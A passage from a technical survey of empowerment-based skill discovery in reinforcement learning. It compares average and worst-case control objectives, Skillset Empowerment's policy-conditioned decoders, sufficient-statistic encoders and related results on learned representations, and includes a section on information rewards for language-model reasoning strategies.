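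If the agent can recognise every context and learn separate behaviour for each, the two objectives do not conflict, because improving its behaviour in one room does not worsen its behaviour in another. The objectives conflict when contexts have to share something. In the example of the two rooms with 32 buttons, suppose the agent has to use one distribution over buttons in both rooms but spends 90% of its time in room 1.

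| Objective | Presses on buttons 1 to 16 | Room 1 | Room 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.19% | 4.07 bits | 0.86 bits | 3.75 bits |
| Worst case | 50% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Under the average objective, the agent loses most of the control available in room 2. The worst-case objective restores that control but reduces control in room 1 by more than one bit. Which objective is better depends on what could go wrong in room 2. If a robot spends a tenth of its time near a staircase, its designer might well prefer the worst-case objective.

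A worst-case objective also has a serious weakness. If the lamps in one room are broken, the minimum is zero whatever the agent does, so learning in the other rooms does not improve the objective. A more sensible objective would be to minimise the largest gap between the agent's control in a context and the most control that context allows. This requires estimating potential empowerment for every context, which is harder than estimating what the agent currently achieves.

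A worst-case objective doesn't make an agent gather information either. Viteri and colleagues scored their DIAYN example by the worse of its two possible worlds. The highest achievable score was the same in both worlds, and the agent still had no reason to read the bit.

Their alarm machine shows how far an average can differ from the worst case when there are infinitely many contexts. They assume an even chance that the alarm never rings, and if it does ring, each later ringing time is half as likely as the one before. An agent that skipped the inspection and has heard nothing for ten alarm readings can guess that the alarm will never ring, and it will be wrong only about once in a thousand times. But that guess is always wrong in the world where the alarm rings at the next reading. No matter how the agent guesses or how long it waits, it is wrong at least half the time in some world.

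With finitely many contexts, a small average shortfall limits how large the shortfall can be in any one of them. Viteri and colleagues show that if the average error is ε and every world has a probability of at least a, the error in any one world is at most ε/a. The same bound applies to control, because no context's shortfall can be negative. If an agent falls short of potential empowerment by 0.05 bits on average, it falls short by at most 0.1 bits in a context that occurs half the time, but it could fall short by as much as 5 bits in a context that occurs once in a hundred episodes.

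## Training one set of parameters for all contexts

An agent that operates in only three rooms could store a separate policy for each. But an agent that starts from camera images may never see the same first image twice, so it needs one set of parameters that works in every context, including new ones. Levy and colleagues train an encoder and a skill-conditioned policy this way, with average control as the objective for both.

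### The objective and what contexts share

Their objective is

max over f and θ of the average over c₀ of I_V(Z; O_n | c₀, f, θ).

Here f is the encoder, c₀ is the context it computes from the first observation, θ stands for the weights of the skill-conditioned policy, and O_n is the observation after n actions. I_V is a lower bound on the information in a single context:

I_V(Z; O_n | c₀, f, θ) = average of [log q(z | c₀, f, θ, o_n) − log p(z)].

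This is the Barber–Agakov bound, except that the decoder q also depends on the encoder and the policy being scored. The encoder affects the result by determining which first observations count as the same context and by supplying the policy's input at every later step.

The encoder has the same weights in every context, but another network, the actor, takes c₀ as input and outputs all of the policy's weights, θ. In the three rooms, it could output weights that favour switch 1 in room 1 and weights that favour switch 2 in room 2. All contexts share the actor's weights, so it can produce a policy for an unfamiliar context, but an update made for one context also changes the policies it outputs for others. θ stays fixed during a skill, but the policy still responds to the encoding of each new observation. Every context has the same uniform distribution of skill codes and the same skill length,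 which was seven actions in all the experiments.

A more common arrangement is a single policy with fixed weights that takes the state as an input. Ji and colleagues train their skills this way. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, they add a recurrent layer of 512 units so the network can use earlier observations. Either arrangement allows different behaviour in different contexts, but Levy and colleagues have the actor output whole policies because they want to score them.

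### Why an outdated decoder undervalues better policies

In the standard training loop, the decoder learns to recognise skills as the current policy performs them, and the same decoder then scores changes to that policy. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) argue in *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment* that this favours policies that resemble the current one over policies with more distinct skills.

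Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills and can end up in four places, A to D. Under the current policy, skills 1 and 2 each lead to A or B at random, and skills 3 and 4 each lead to C or D at random. The final place reveals the pair but not which of the two skills the agent used, so the agent has 1 bit of control. A decoder fitted to this policy might give each of the two plausible skills a probability of 0.49 and each of the others 0.01.

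| Policy | True information | Score from the old decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |
| Skills 1, 2, 3, 4 lead to A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Skills 1, 2, 3, 4 lead to A, C, B, D | 2 bits | −1.84 bits |

Both alternatives double the agent's control. One scores no higher than the current policy under the old decoder, and the other scores much lower because skills 2 and 3 now end in states where that decoder gives them low probability. A decoder trained on either alternative would give that alternative a score of nearly 2 bits.

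The pattern arises because mutual information is convex in the channel. With a fixed decoder, the bound is a weighted sum of the channel's probabilities, so it is linear in the channel. If the decoder is exactly right for the current policy, the bound is tangent to the true information at that policy. The two agree for very small changes in the policy, so the standard method correctly identifies which small steps help. For larger changes, the bound can fall well below the true information.

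Skillset Empowerment, the method in the 2024 paper, gives the decoder the candidate policy's parameters as an input and trains it on outcomes that the candidate produces. Training therefore narrows the gap between the bound and the true information for each candidate separately. The new decoder can still output the old decoder's probabilities if those fit a candidate best, so with enough training and capacity the gap is never larger than with the old decoder.

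Levy and colleagues tested this from a single starting state in highly random simulations. In one of them, after each action the agent jumped to the same position in one of four rooms, chosen at random, so it could control its position within a room but not which room it was in. Skillset Empowerment learned 5.1 nats of skills, or about 164 skills, each aimed at a particular position in whichever room the agent landed in. VIC, which uses the standard decoder, reached 0.2 nats. A goal-reaching agent, whose fixed decoder treats every exact location as a separate target, reached 0.3 nats and learned only to move to the corners.

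### One critic for each weight

If the decoder depends on the whole policy, the reward for any single action does too, so ordinary reinforcement learning no longer fits the problem. Levy and colleagues instead treat choosing a policy as a bandit problem, in which an agent makes a single choice and receives a score for it. The actor chooses the full list of policy weights, and the score is I_V.

To improve, the actor needs to know how the score would change if it output different weights. Usually a critic, a network that predicts scores, supplies this. But the list has at least 392 weights in these experiments and could have thousands, and both the critic and the decoder would need all of them as inputs. The chain rule of calculus offers a way round this. If λ_j is one of the actor's own weights, then

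dI_V/dλ_j = Σ (dI_V/dθ_i) × (dθ_i/dλ_j),

with the sum running over the policy weights θ_i. The second factor comes directly from the actor. The first is the effect of changing one policy weight while the others stay fixed, which a small critic can learn. The method therefore uses a separate critic and a separate decoder for each policy weight. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The actor takes a context and outputs the policy weights.
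2. For each weight, the program adds noise to that weight alone and runs skills with the altered policy in a model of the environment. It trains that weight's decoder to identify the skill from the context, the altered weight and the outcome.
3. It trains that weight's critic to predict I_V from the context and the altered weight.
4. It adjusts the actor to increase the sum of the critics' predictions.

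Each decoder and critic gets 300 updates per round. Each takes only one policy weight as input because the others stay at the actor's values. Those values change when the actor does, so the decoders and critics have to keep learning. The noise lets the critics train on policies on either side of the current one, where the true information can exceed the old decoder's straight-line estimate. Each critic is trained on changes to only one weight, so none can detect an improvement that requires changing two weights together.

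The encoder and the policies train in alternation, and the policies stay fixed while the encoder trains. A second actor outputs the encoder's weights, and each weight again has its own decoder and critic. This actor always receives the same input because one encoder has to handle every observation. Its critics predict the average of I_V over all contexts, whereas each policy critic predicts I_V for the context it receives.

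### How many skills the agents learned

Levy and colleagues compared the full method with earlier ones in six small environments where the agent could start almost anywhere. In the 2D room, the agent observes its position as two coordinates. A noisy version of this room adds two random numbers to each observation. The other four use 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They are a black room with a white agent, the same room with a randomly changing background, two hallways that cross in a plus shape, and a room with an object the agent can push when it is close enough.

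The table shows how much information the learned skills contain, in nats. "Unconditioned decoder" is the full method with a decoder that does not receive the policy's parameters.

| Environment | Full method | Unconditioned decoder | VIC | DIAYN | CSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D room | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Noisy 2D room | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Image room | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
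| Noisy image room | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Crossing hallways | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Pushing an object | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

In the 2D room, 8.0 nats correspond to about 2,980 distinct skills, compared with about 60 for VIC's 4.1 nats. In the plain room, the full method learned about 300 skills from images, while VIC's 0.3 nats correspond to little more than one.

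The most informative comparison is with the unconditioned decoder, because only one component differs. Removing the policy's parameters from the decoder's input lost 2.5 to 4.0 nats in every environment, which means 12 to 55 times fewer skills. This is good evidence that an outdated decoder hinders training, at least in environments of this size.

The scores of the earlier methods are harder to interpret. A score below zero reflects a poor decoder, so the skills may have been more distinct than the score indicates. CSF is also at a disadvantage because it doesn't train its policy to maximise this quantity. Levy and colleagues point out that earlier papers on skill discovery did not report the mutual information of their skills, so it was unclear how well the methods worked. They chose simple environments partly so that they could check the scores by eye. When they plotted the end points of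 1,000 random skills run from a single starting point, the points covered much of the area the agent could reach.

### Whether mutual information alone is enough

These results bear on a dispute about why earlier methods learned so few useful skills. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that DIAYN taught a simulated ant to adopt various postures on the spot instead of walking. They blamed the objective itself. Mutual information stays the same when outcomes are rescaled or otherwise reversibly transformed, so training can settle on small movements, which are easier to learn. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument, and *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) adds that neural networks can easily detect tiny numerical differences between skills.

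Park and colleagues derived their alternative from the standard bound. Suppose the decoder estimates the skill code z as φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the change in an encoding φ between the first state and the last, and assumes a Gaussian error of fixed width around this estimate. Up to a constant, the bound is then

average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z − ½ × average of |φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)|².

The first term rewards a change in the direction z, and the second penalises large changes. They kept the first term, which METRA later adopted as its reward, and replaced the second with a limit on how far apart φ can place two states. Their limit depends on how much the states' coordinates differ, whereas METRA's depends on the number of steps between the states.

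Levy and colleagues reply that the problem was the bound, not mutual information. Their agent learned thousands of skills in a continuous room without a reward for distance. Zheng and colleagues' agent had discovered no skills when it maximised the full information bound, but their decoder did not receive the policy's parameters either. Their result is therefore consistent with Levy and colleagues' explanation but does not confirm it.

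With a continuous range of skill codes and some noise, mutual information does reward travelling farther. Suppose noise blurs each end position over a patch 10 centimetres wide. If the agent's skills cover a square 1 metre wide, it has roughly 100 distinguishable end positions, or 6.6 bits. If they cover a square 2 metres wide, it has about 400, or 8.6 bits. Rescaling the outcomes does not change these figures, because it stretches the noise along with the distances. In a simulator without noise, however, even a tiny area contains unlimited distinguishable positions, so Park and colleagues' objection applies in full.

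The fixed-width decoder in the formula above also limits the score. The score reaches its maximum as soon as the estimate equals z, even if the agent has barely moved and the true information could still increase.

Each side has mostly tested its claim in environments that suit it. In Levy and colleagues' rooms, position is almost the only thing an agent can control, so more information has to mean better coverage. An ant can also increase information by varying its joint positions, so a high score would not guarantee that it walks. Park and colleagues measured how much of the environment their agents covered, which does not show how many skills a tight information bound would have produced. *Hierarchical Empowerment* comes closest to reconciling the two sides, since its ants covered a large area with an information objective. However, it relied on a goal-reaching decoder and rewarded the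 agent for having a large set of achievable goals.

Ji and colleagues combine the two approaches because they want the exploration that comes with an unnormalised reward but need a true lower bound to estimate a state's potential empowerment. In Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter, they obtained the largest estimates of empowerment by annealing the reward, or changing it gradually during training.

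### Computation and the need for a simulator

Training a decoder and a critic for every weight takes a lot of computation. In the 2D room, the policy has 392 weights and the encoder 424, so the method requires 1,632 additional networks. With 300 updates each, one pass through both algorithms takes about 490,000 updates. Levy and colleagues needed around 1,000 passes to learn thousands of skills there, or about 490 million updates of these small networks, and around 3,000 passes for the image environments. The pushing task required 2,624 additional networks. A policy with a million weights would need two million additional networks, so the method as it stands cannot train networks of the size common elsewhere in machine learning, which is the other reason the environments are so simple.

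The method also assumes that the agent already has a model of the environment's dynamics. In every round, it scores hundreds of slightly different policies, and it must run many skills again for each score. A simulator can do these runs in parallel, but a robot would have to do them one after another. Learning a simulator from experience is possible in principle, but difficult when observations are large and noisy.

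*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) reduces what the model has to predict by replacing the next observation with an encoding of it. In the room with the randomly changing background, a full simulator would have to generate 1,024 pixels, most of them random. To recognise skills, the decoder needs only the features that depend on what the agent did. An encoding that kept nothing would be easy to predict, but the decoder could not identify any skills from it. The predictions also have to match encodings of real outcomes, since otherwise the model could overestimate the agent's control.

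With this simpler model, the agents learned about as many skills as Skillset Empowerment did with a simulator. But the skills were short, open-loop action sequences from a single starting state. Levy and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the approach with their encoder and varied starting points.

### Language models with prompts as contexts

A language model also has to handle many contexts with one set of parameters. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, treat the prompt x as the context and the written answer as the outcome. The skill code z is a number from 1 to 5, which they insert before the question as a strategy label. They train the model by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and a second reward for answers that are specific to their strategy:

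r = Σ log [p(y_t | x, z, earlier tokens) / ((1/5) Σ p(y_t | x, z′, earlier tokens))].

The outer sum runs over the answer's tokens y_t (words or pieces of words), and the inner sum runs over the five strategies z′. This method needs no decoder, because the model can calculate how likely its own text would be under each strategy.

The reward compares the five strategies' answers only within the same prompt. Training draws small batches of prompts, so the objective averages the information within each prompt over all the training prompts. This objective has the same form as Levy and colleagues', with about 80 million trainable weights shared by every prompt.

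However, the reward is not exactly mutual information. After a few words of Spanish, a reader may already know that the model is using its Spanish strategy, and later words then reveal nothing new. But the formula weights the five strategies equally at every token, so each further Spanish word earns more reward. This encourages differences that persist through the whole answer. Five strategies can carry at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats of information, yet the average reward late in two of the Qwen runs was 8.05, so we cannot read the reward as a count of skills.

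Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts was correct, with the single-attempt success rate in brackets. For each kind of training, it gives the run with the highest five-attempt rate.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
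|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 86.0% (53.4%) | 89.8% (58.5%) | 93.0% (64.7%) |
| Llama 3.1–8B | 90.4% (77.0%) | 93.2% (84.2%) | 94.0% (78.0%) |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.4% (31.2%) | 75.6% (36.2%) | 60.6% (20.4%) |

The paper reports average gains of about 3 percentage points over five attempts for Qwen and Llama, compared with training on correctness alone. The evidence for Qwen is fairly consistent. For Llama, the best run with both rewards solved only four more test problems than the best run with correctness alone, and it succeeded less often on single attempts. The smallest model got worse on both measures. These results exclude runs that collapsed or did not learn to distinguish the strategies, which left three of the four runs with both rewards for Qwen, and one of four each for Llama and the smallest model.

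In a common form of collapse, the model wrote a different kind of gibberish for each strategy. Gibberish is an easy way to make strategies distinguishable, so this is the same weakness as in the example of the dial with many settings. Shah and colleagues had to use a checkpoint from before training collapsed, but the information reward still improved Qwen's result from 86.0% to 91.2% without any correct answers to learn from.

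Distinct strategies can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, even if they are no more accurate on average. If two independent attempts each succeed half the time, at least one succeeds with probability 75%. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time on a given problem and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least one succeeds with probability 91%. Shah and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the strategies together reproduce the original model's distribution of answers and that strategies with different answers also differ in how often they succeed.

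The trade-off is starker in a small arithmetic task. With only the correctness reward, the model gave nearly the same answer every time and solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt or five. Adding the information reward raised success over five attempts to 89.7% but lowered single-attempt success to 39.0%. When the researchers started from a stronger model and penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, the information reward no longer helped.

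On GSM8K, using 10 or 20 strategies instead of 5 also did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Shah and colleagues suggest that many of these problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways, so the extra strategies were redundant or unhelpful.

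## Why average empowerment favours encoders that predict the effects of actions

Levy and colleagues train their encoder with an objective that rewards average control and has no term for keeping or discarding particular features. In the example of three rooms with different working switches, suppose the agent sees a room number, presses one switch and then sees only the lamp. As before, it has 0 bits of control if its encoder ignores the number, about 0.55 bits on average if the encoder merges rooms 2 and 3, and the full 1 bit if the encoder separates all three. The objective therefore favours the encoder that separates all three. The number matters only because it reveals which switch works, so an encoder can discard the number's colour or typeface without reducing the agent's control.

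Levy and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call x = f_x(o) a sufficient statistic of the observation o if someone who has only x can predict the next observation, after any action, as well as someone who has the whole of o:

p(o_{t+1} | o_t, x_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} | x_t, a_t).

Their theorem compares such an encoder f_x with any other encoder f_c:

average over c₀ of E(c₀, f_c) ≤ average over x₀ of E(x₀, f_x),

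where E is the largest information between skill and final observation that any skill-conditioned policy can achieve from the given context. No encoder has a higher average empowerment than one that outputs sufficient statistics.

Sufficient statistics are also what an agent needs to learn a task. If rewards depend on observations, x predicts the rewards that follow each action as well as o does. An algorithm can therefore compute the same Q-value, the expected total reward after an action, from either x or o.

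### How the proof works

The proof starts with an agent that has an arbitrary encoder f_c and the best policies for that encoder. It then changes the agent in three steps, none of which lowers its average control.

The first step reveals what the encoder has hidden. A context c₀ may stand for several values of the sufficient statistic x₀. The channel from skill to outcome is then a blurred average of the channels for the separate values. Because mutual information is convex in the channel,

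I(Z; O_n | c₀) ≤ average over x₀ of I(Z; O_n | c₀, x₀).

The agent behaves as before, but whoever interprets the outcome now knows x₀. The inequality requires the choice of skill code to be independent of x₀, which holds here because the codes come from the same uniform distribution for every x₀.

The agent still acts on the old encoder's output, so the next step replaces its policy with one that takes x as input. In each situation x_t, the new policy chooses each action with the same average probability as the old one. Suppose a light flickers red or green at random, and the old policy turned left on red and right on green. The new policy ignores the light and turns left with the same probability that the light is red.

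This replacement assumes that the observations are Markov, so that the agent needs no memory of earlier ones, and that x is a sufficient statistic. The next observation then depends only on x_t and the action. If the agent reaches each situation equally often under the old and new policies at one step, it also does so at the next, and so on up to the final observation. The skills therefore carry the same information as before. If several old contexts share the same x₀, the new policy can copy the old policy's behaviour in the best of them, which may raise the average.

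A photograph of a ball in flight breaks the Markov assumption because it shows the ball's position but not its velocity. The same action can lead to different outcomes from identical photographs, so the step-by-step argument fails. Levy and colleagues leave such settings to future work. They also note that the new policy may need to know how many steps have passed, since the share of red moments could change during a skill. The argument matches situations at each step rather than matching whole paths, which is enough because the outcome is a single observation.

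In the last step, the agent re-optimises its policy for each x₀ separately. The replacement policy is one of its options, so the best policy gives at least as much information as the replacement. This assumes that the agent can find the maximum over all policies.

For the three rooms, the average control after each change is as follows.

| Encoder | Original agent | Interpreter learns the room | Agent re-optimises for each room |
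|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the room | 0 bits | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| Merges rooms 2 and 3 | 0.55 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Separates all three | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The top row assumes that the agent presses the three switches equally often. In the merged rooms, where switch 1 never works, one of the best policies for the blurred channel presses switch 1 60% of the time and switches 2 and 3 20% of the time each. Someone who knew the room would then get H₂(0.2) = 0.72 bits from seeing the lamp. Pressing switches 2 and 3 half the time each adds the remaining 0.28 bits, for a total of 1 bit in both rooms, because the agent then presses the working switch half the time.

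### A tighter ceiling than Capdepuy's

Capdepuy had already proved that no context gives an agent more average empowerment than knowledge of the full state. His proof covers actions that the agent chooses in advance, whereas the newer theorem covers skills that react to observations. Levy and colleagues also prove that sufficient statistics of observations can give no more average empowerment than full states. The two ceilings are therefore in the order

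any encoder ≤ sufficient statistics ≤ full states.

The difference matters when the agent cannot see the full state. Suppose the agent has a single press, and its first observation shows only whether it is in room 1. Whether it is in room 1 is then a sufficient statistic, and it gives an average empowerment of 0.55 bits. Capdepuy's ceiling is 1 bit because the full state includes the room number. Measured against that ceiling, a perfect encoder would seem to lose nearly half of the available control, although no encoder could recover information missing from its input.

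### Compression needs a separate incentive

The whole observation is a sufficient statistic of itself, so an encoder that copies its input also achieves the maximum average empowerment. All sufficient encoders achieve the same value, because the theorem applies to any two of them in either order. Maximising average empowerment therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer a short representation to a long one.

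Capdepuy added such a reason explicitly. He searched for a context C, computed from the agent's recent history H, that maximises

E(A → S | C) − λ I(H;C).

The first term is the empowerment that the context provides, and the second is a penalty, scaled by λ, on how much history the context retains. He tested this on his 8 by 8 grid, where the agent has 0.25 bits of empowerment without a context. The history consisted of the last action and the current sensor reading, which together had an entropy of 3.86 bits. With λ = 0.01 and six possible context values, the method found contexts that retained only about 2 bits of the history but gave 0.69 bits of empowerment, as much as the full history gives.

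When Capdepuy varied λ, the gain in empowerment rose almost linearly with the information retained and never seemed to exceed it. He suggested that experiments in other settings might confirm this as a general limit. The two rooms with 32 buttons are a counterexample, since 1 bit of information about the room adds 2.09 bits of control.

### Insufficient encoders can also reach the maximum

More seriously, an encoder can reach the ceiling while merging observations that a sufficient statistic would separate. Suppose the room number stays visible after the press, so the final observation includes the number and the lamp. An agent whose encoder merges rooms 2 and 3 can press switches 2 and 3 half the time each when it starts in either room. The lamp then lights half the time, and anyone who sees the lamp and the number can tell whether the agent pressed the working switch. Merging the two rooms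 therefore leaves the agent's empowerment at the full 1 bit.

When someone asks the agent to light the lamp in one of the merged rooms, it succeeds half the time, whereas an agent that could tell the rooms apart would always succeed. Merging all three rooms would lower average control to 0.92 bits, the most that one shared policy can achieve, even with the number visible at the end.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta et al., 2021) proves that a closely related objective has the same weakness. The objective trains an encoder to maximise I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), where Z is the encoded state. Like empowerment, this is the information between an action and a later state, but the distribution of actions is fixed. In the paper's counterexample, the encoder merges two states from which the same action leads to different places.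 Each encoded transition still identifies the action, so the objective is at its maximum, but an agent that plans with this encoding earns only half the achievable reward. Requiring the encoder to predict the current reward as well does not help if the two merged states have the same reward.

Merging two states can also leave empowerment unchanged when they differ only in the effects of an action the agent never uses. Bastankhah and colleagues describe two states, H and K. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J 20% of the time from H and 50% of the time from K, and otherwise to L. The agent gets 1 bit from the two reliable actions and would lose information by using the third. An encoder can therefore merge H and K without lowering empowerment, even though its output no longer predicts what the third action does.

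How much this matters depends on what the representation is for. Rakelly and colleagues distinguish preserving the best policy from preserving the Q-value of every action. If rewards depend only on the state reached, merging H and K preserves the best choice among the three actions, because the third can never beat both of the others, but it misrepresents the third action's Q-value. Rakelly and colleagues cite an earlier proof that reinforcement learning may fail to find the best policy from such a representation, even when the representation can express that policy.

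An unused action can also be the best for some task. In the earlier example of the garden, kitchen and cellar, the agent left out a policy that spends 20% of its time in the cellar, although that policy was the best for a cellar task. If two starting states differed only in whether that policy worked, merging them might not reduce empowerment, but the agent could no longer choose the policy only in the state where it works.

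Finally, a sufficient statistic has to include predictable parts of the observation that the agent cannot influence. Encoding these parts does not raise empowerment unless they change what actions do. Rakelly and colleagues tested the consequences in a video game where the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze them, and trained agents to play from the encoded images. Agents using the encoder trained with the action-identifying objective learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. This encoder did not record the fruit's position precisely, since the fruit falls the same way whatever the paddle does.

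Rakelly and colleagues prove that a different objective, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), guarantees a sufficient representation for every reward that depends on the state. It rewards an encoder for producing varied outputs that can be predicted from the previous output and action. In their experiments, it worked in every version of the game. However, the guarantee requires the encoder to retain everything predictable, including features that no later task will need. They conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for all tasks.

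*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves that the training method contrastive successor features (CSF) can recover an environment's true features up to a linear transformation. The proof requires that CSF scores skills with an inner product of features and that its skills are sufficiently diverse, so the result does not extend to every encoder that maximises empowerment.

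### Trained, random and missing encoders

To test how much the encoder contributes, Levy and colleagues changed it and kept the rest of their method the same. In one version, they fixed the encoder at its random initial weights. In another, they gave the policy the raw observation, but they ran this version only where observations were short lists of numbers. The table gives the information in the learned skills, in nats.

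| Environment | Trained encoder | Fixed random encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D room | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Noisy 2D room | 7.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Image room | 5.7 | 2.4 | not run |
| Noisy image room | 4.7 | 1.9 | not run |
| Crossing hallways | 4.5 | 2.4 | not run |
| Pushing an object | 6.4 | 3.6 | not run |

In the plain 2D room, the encoder hardly matters. The observation is only the agent's two coordinates, and a random network that turns two numbers into five will probably keep most positions distinct. In every other environment, training the encoder added 2.1 to 3.3 nats over leaving it random, or roughly 8 to 27 times as many skills.

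The results from the noisy 2D room appear to contradict the theorem. Observations in this room contain the agent's coordinates and two random numbers, so the raw observation is a sufficient statistic and no encoder should beat it. Yet agents with a trained encoder reached 7.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for those without one, which corresponds to about 20 times as many skills.

The theorem compares the best possible policies, while the table shows what training achieved, so the two don't contradict each other. Levy and colleagues suggest that two observations can be numerically close but require different policies. For example, two observations might contain similar random numbers and nearby agent positions, only one of which is next to a wall. An encoder that moves such observations apart makes it easier for the actor to output a different policy for each. The policies are also small networks,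 with two hidden layers of 16 units, so they may have trouble filtering out noise that an ideal policy would ignore.

The improvement came from training the encoder to raise control. Adding another network was not enough, because the random encoder did no better than the raw observation. Shorter inputs cannot explain the improvement either, since the encoder turns four numbers into five. Part of the difference could still come from measurement. Every score is a lower bound that depends on a decoder, and the decoder also receives the context as an input, so noise in the context may have made it less accurate.

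### Reaching goals from the learned representation

A high information score does not show that a representation is useful for anything else. Levy and colleagues therefore reused the encoders from the image room, its noisy version and the crossing hallways to train agents to reach chosen goals. Each agent received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached its goal. One kind of agent learned to use the encoded observation to choose single actions, and another learned to choose among the skills from the earlier training.

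Both kinds learned to reach their goals in all three environments, and the agents that chose skills learned fastest. Agents that used a random encoder failed at every task, although the same kind of encoder had supported about 11 skills (2.4 nats) in the image room. The random encoding must therefore have kept some information about position, but not in a form that let an agent learn to reach precise goals.

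We would expect these results if the trained encoders output sufficient statistics, but we would also expect them from any encoder that preserves the agent's position. The goals were all places that the agent could move to. None of the tasks depended on something outside its control, like the falling fruit, and a representation trained for empowerment would be most likely to fail on tasks of that kind. A random encoder is also a weak baseline, and a comparison with an encoder trained to predict future observations would have been more informative.

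### Representations of outcomes

Choi and colleagues had already described empowerment training as representation learning in 2021, but they studied the decoder's representation. Their policy receives the state itself. The decoder estimates the skill code from the state the agent reaches, and they interpret this code as a goal. Training the decoder therefore determines which differences between outcomes count as different goals. The theorem about sufficient statistics concerns the encoding of starting points and policy inputs, so it does not apply to this representation.

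In one experiment, an agent moved a point around a flat area but observed its coordinates only after a random matrix had mixed them. The skill codes were drawn uniformly from a rectangle, and the decoder estimated each code as a linear function Ao of the observation o. The learned matrix A undid the mixing, apart from rotations and reflections. This also worked when the random matrix turned the two coordinates into ten numbers, so the decoder had found the two directions in which the agent could move.

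More flexible decoders can achieve a tighter bound in principle, but they are harder to train. Early in training, skills are nearly random, and a neural network can learn to recognise them from accidental differences. Choi and colleagues addressed this with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The decoder's accuracy in identifying skills rose from 91% to 96% with 20 skills, but fell from 83% to 78% with 50. This suggests that the limit can also prevent a decoder from making distinctions it needs.

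They also proposed a test of whether the learned goals are useful. The decoder converts a chosen target state into a skill code, the agent runs that skill, and the experimenter measures how far the result is from the target. For walking robots, they compared velocities instead of positions. The test and the information score can give conflicting results. For example, they trained a simulated humanoid on 1,000 skills, with and without relabelling each past attempt as the skill its final state most resembled. Relabelling raised the information bound from −8.9 to 3.4 and the decoder's accuracy from 10% to 76%. But the squared error in reaching target velocities rose from 0.33 to 1.57. The agent was worse at producing the requested movements even though its skills were easier to recognise.

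## Which features the learned representations keep and which they ignore

Choi and colleagues study only how the decoder encodes the outcome. Bastankhah and colleagues also study how it encodes the starting state, and ask which features each encoding keeps.

### Two representations in one decoder

They write the decoder as

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s₊)).

The forward representation φ encodes the starting state, and the backward representation ψ encodes the outcome. Both are minimal by assumption, so they keep only what helps to identify the skill. As a result, φ groups starting states by what the agent can do from them, and ψ groups outcomes by how the agent reaches them.

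Suppose a skill ends when the agent arrives at a door, and a coin toss decides whether the door is locked. The same skills lead to the locked door and the open one, so the lock's state doesn't help identify which skill the agent was running, and ψ merges the two situations. This holds even for a biased coin, because the odds are the same for every skill. But φ has to separate the two situations as starting points, because an agent at the open door can go through to places that an agent at the locked door can't reach.

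The reverse happens with two porches that open onto the same hall. An agent can reach the same places from either porch, so φ merges them. But one skill ends in the left porch and another in the right, so ψ has to separate them.

The backward representation ψ is a natural way to describe goals because, if the decoder is smooth enough, two outcomes have similar values of ψ when mostly the same policies reach both. A skill that reaches one will therefore probably reach the other.

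Bastankhah and colleagues computed the best skills exactly in a small environment and found both kinds of merging. They then forced the decoder to treat two outcomes alike because the two were equivalent as starting points. Empowerment fell from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero, since the skill could be identified only by telling those outcomes apart. METRA and CSF use one encoder for both roles, but this need not cause the same loss of empowerment, because a shared encoder can keep every distinction that either role requires. It then keeps more detail than each role needs on its own.

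### Swapped buttons

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that φ merges any two states where each action in one has a counterpart in the other that leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. For example, it merges two versions of a video game state that differ only in which button makes the character jump and which makes it crouch. A skill that jumped in one version and crouched in the other would blend the results of the jumping skill and the crouching skill. Skills that maximise mutual information lie at the corners of the achievable set, so they never include such a blend.

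The proof only works if the agent can pass through both versions during one skill. If it can't, no blend arises, and a code that means "jump" in one version and "crouch" in the other carries just as much information as a code with the same meaning in both, because the decoder's input shows which version the skill started in. With such a code, φ would have to record the version.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the prediction in PointMaze, where the agent steers a point through a maze. Each episode took place in one of two rooms. In the second room, a given push moved the point twice as far as in the first, but the strongest push allowed was half as strong. During training, the representations of matching positions in the two rooms quickly became similar. The room number stayed in the state for the whole episode, so the theorem does not strictly apply, and the similarity may be partly due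 to how networks generalise between similar inputs.

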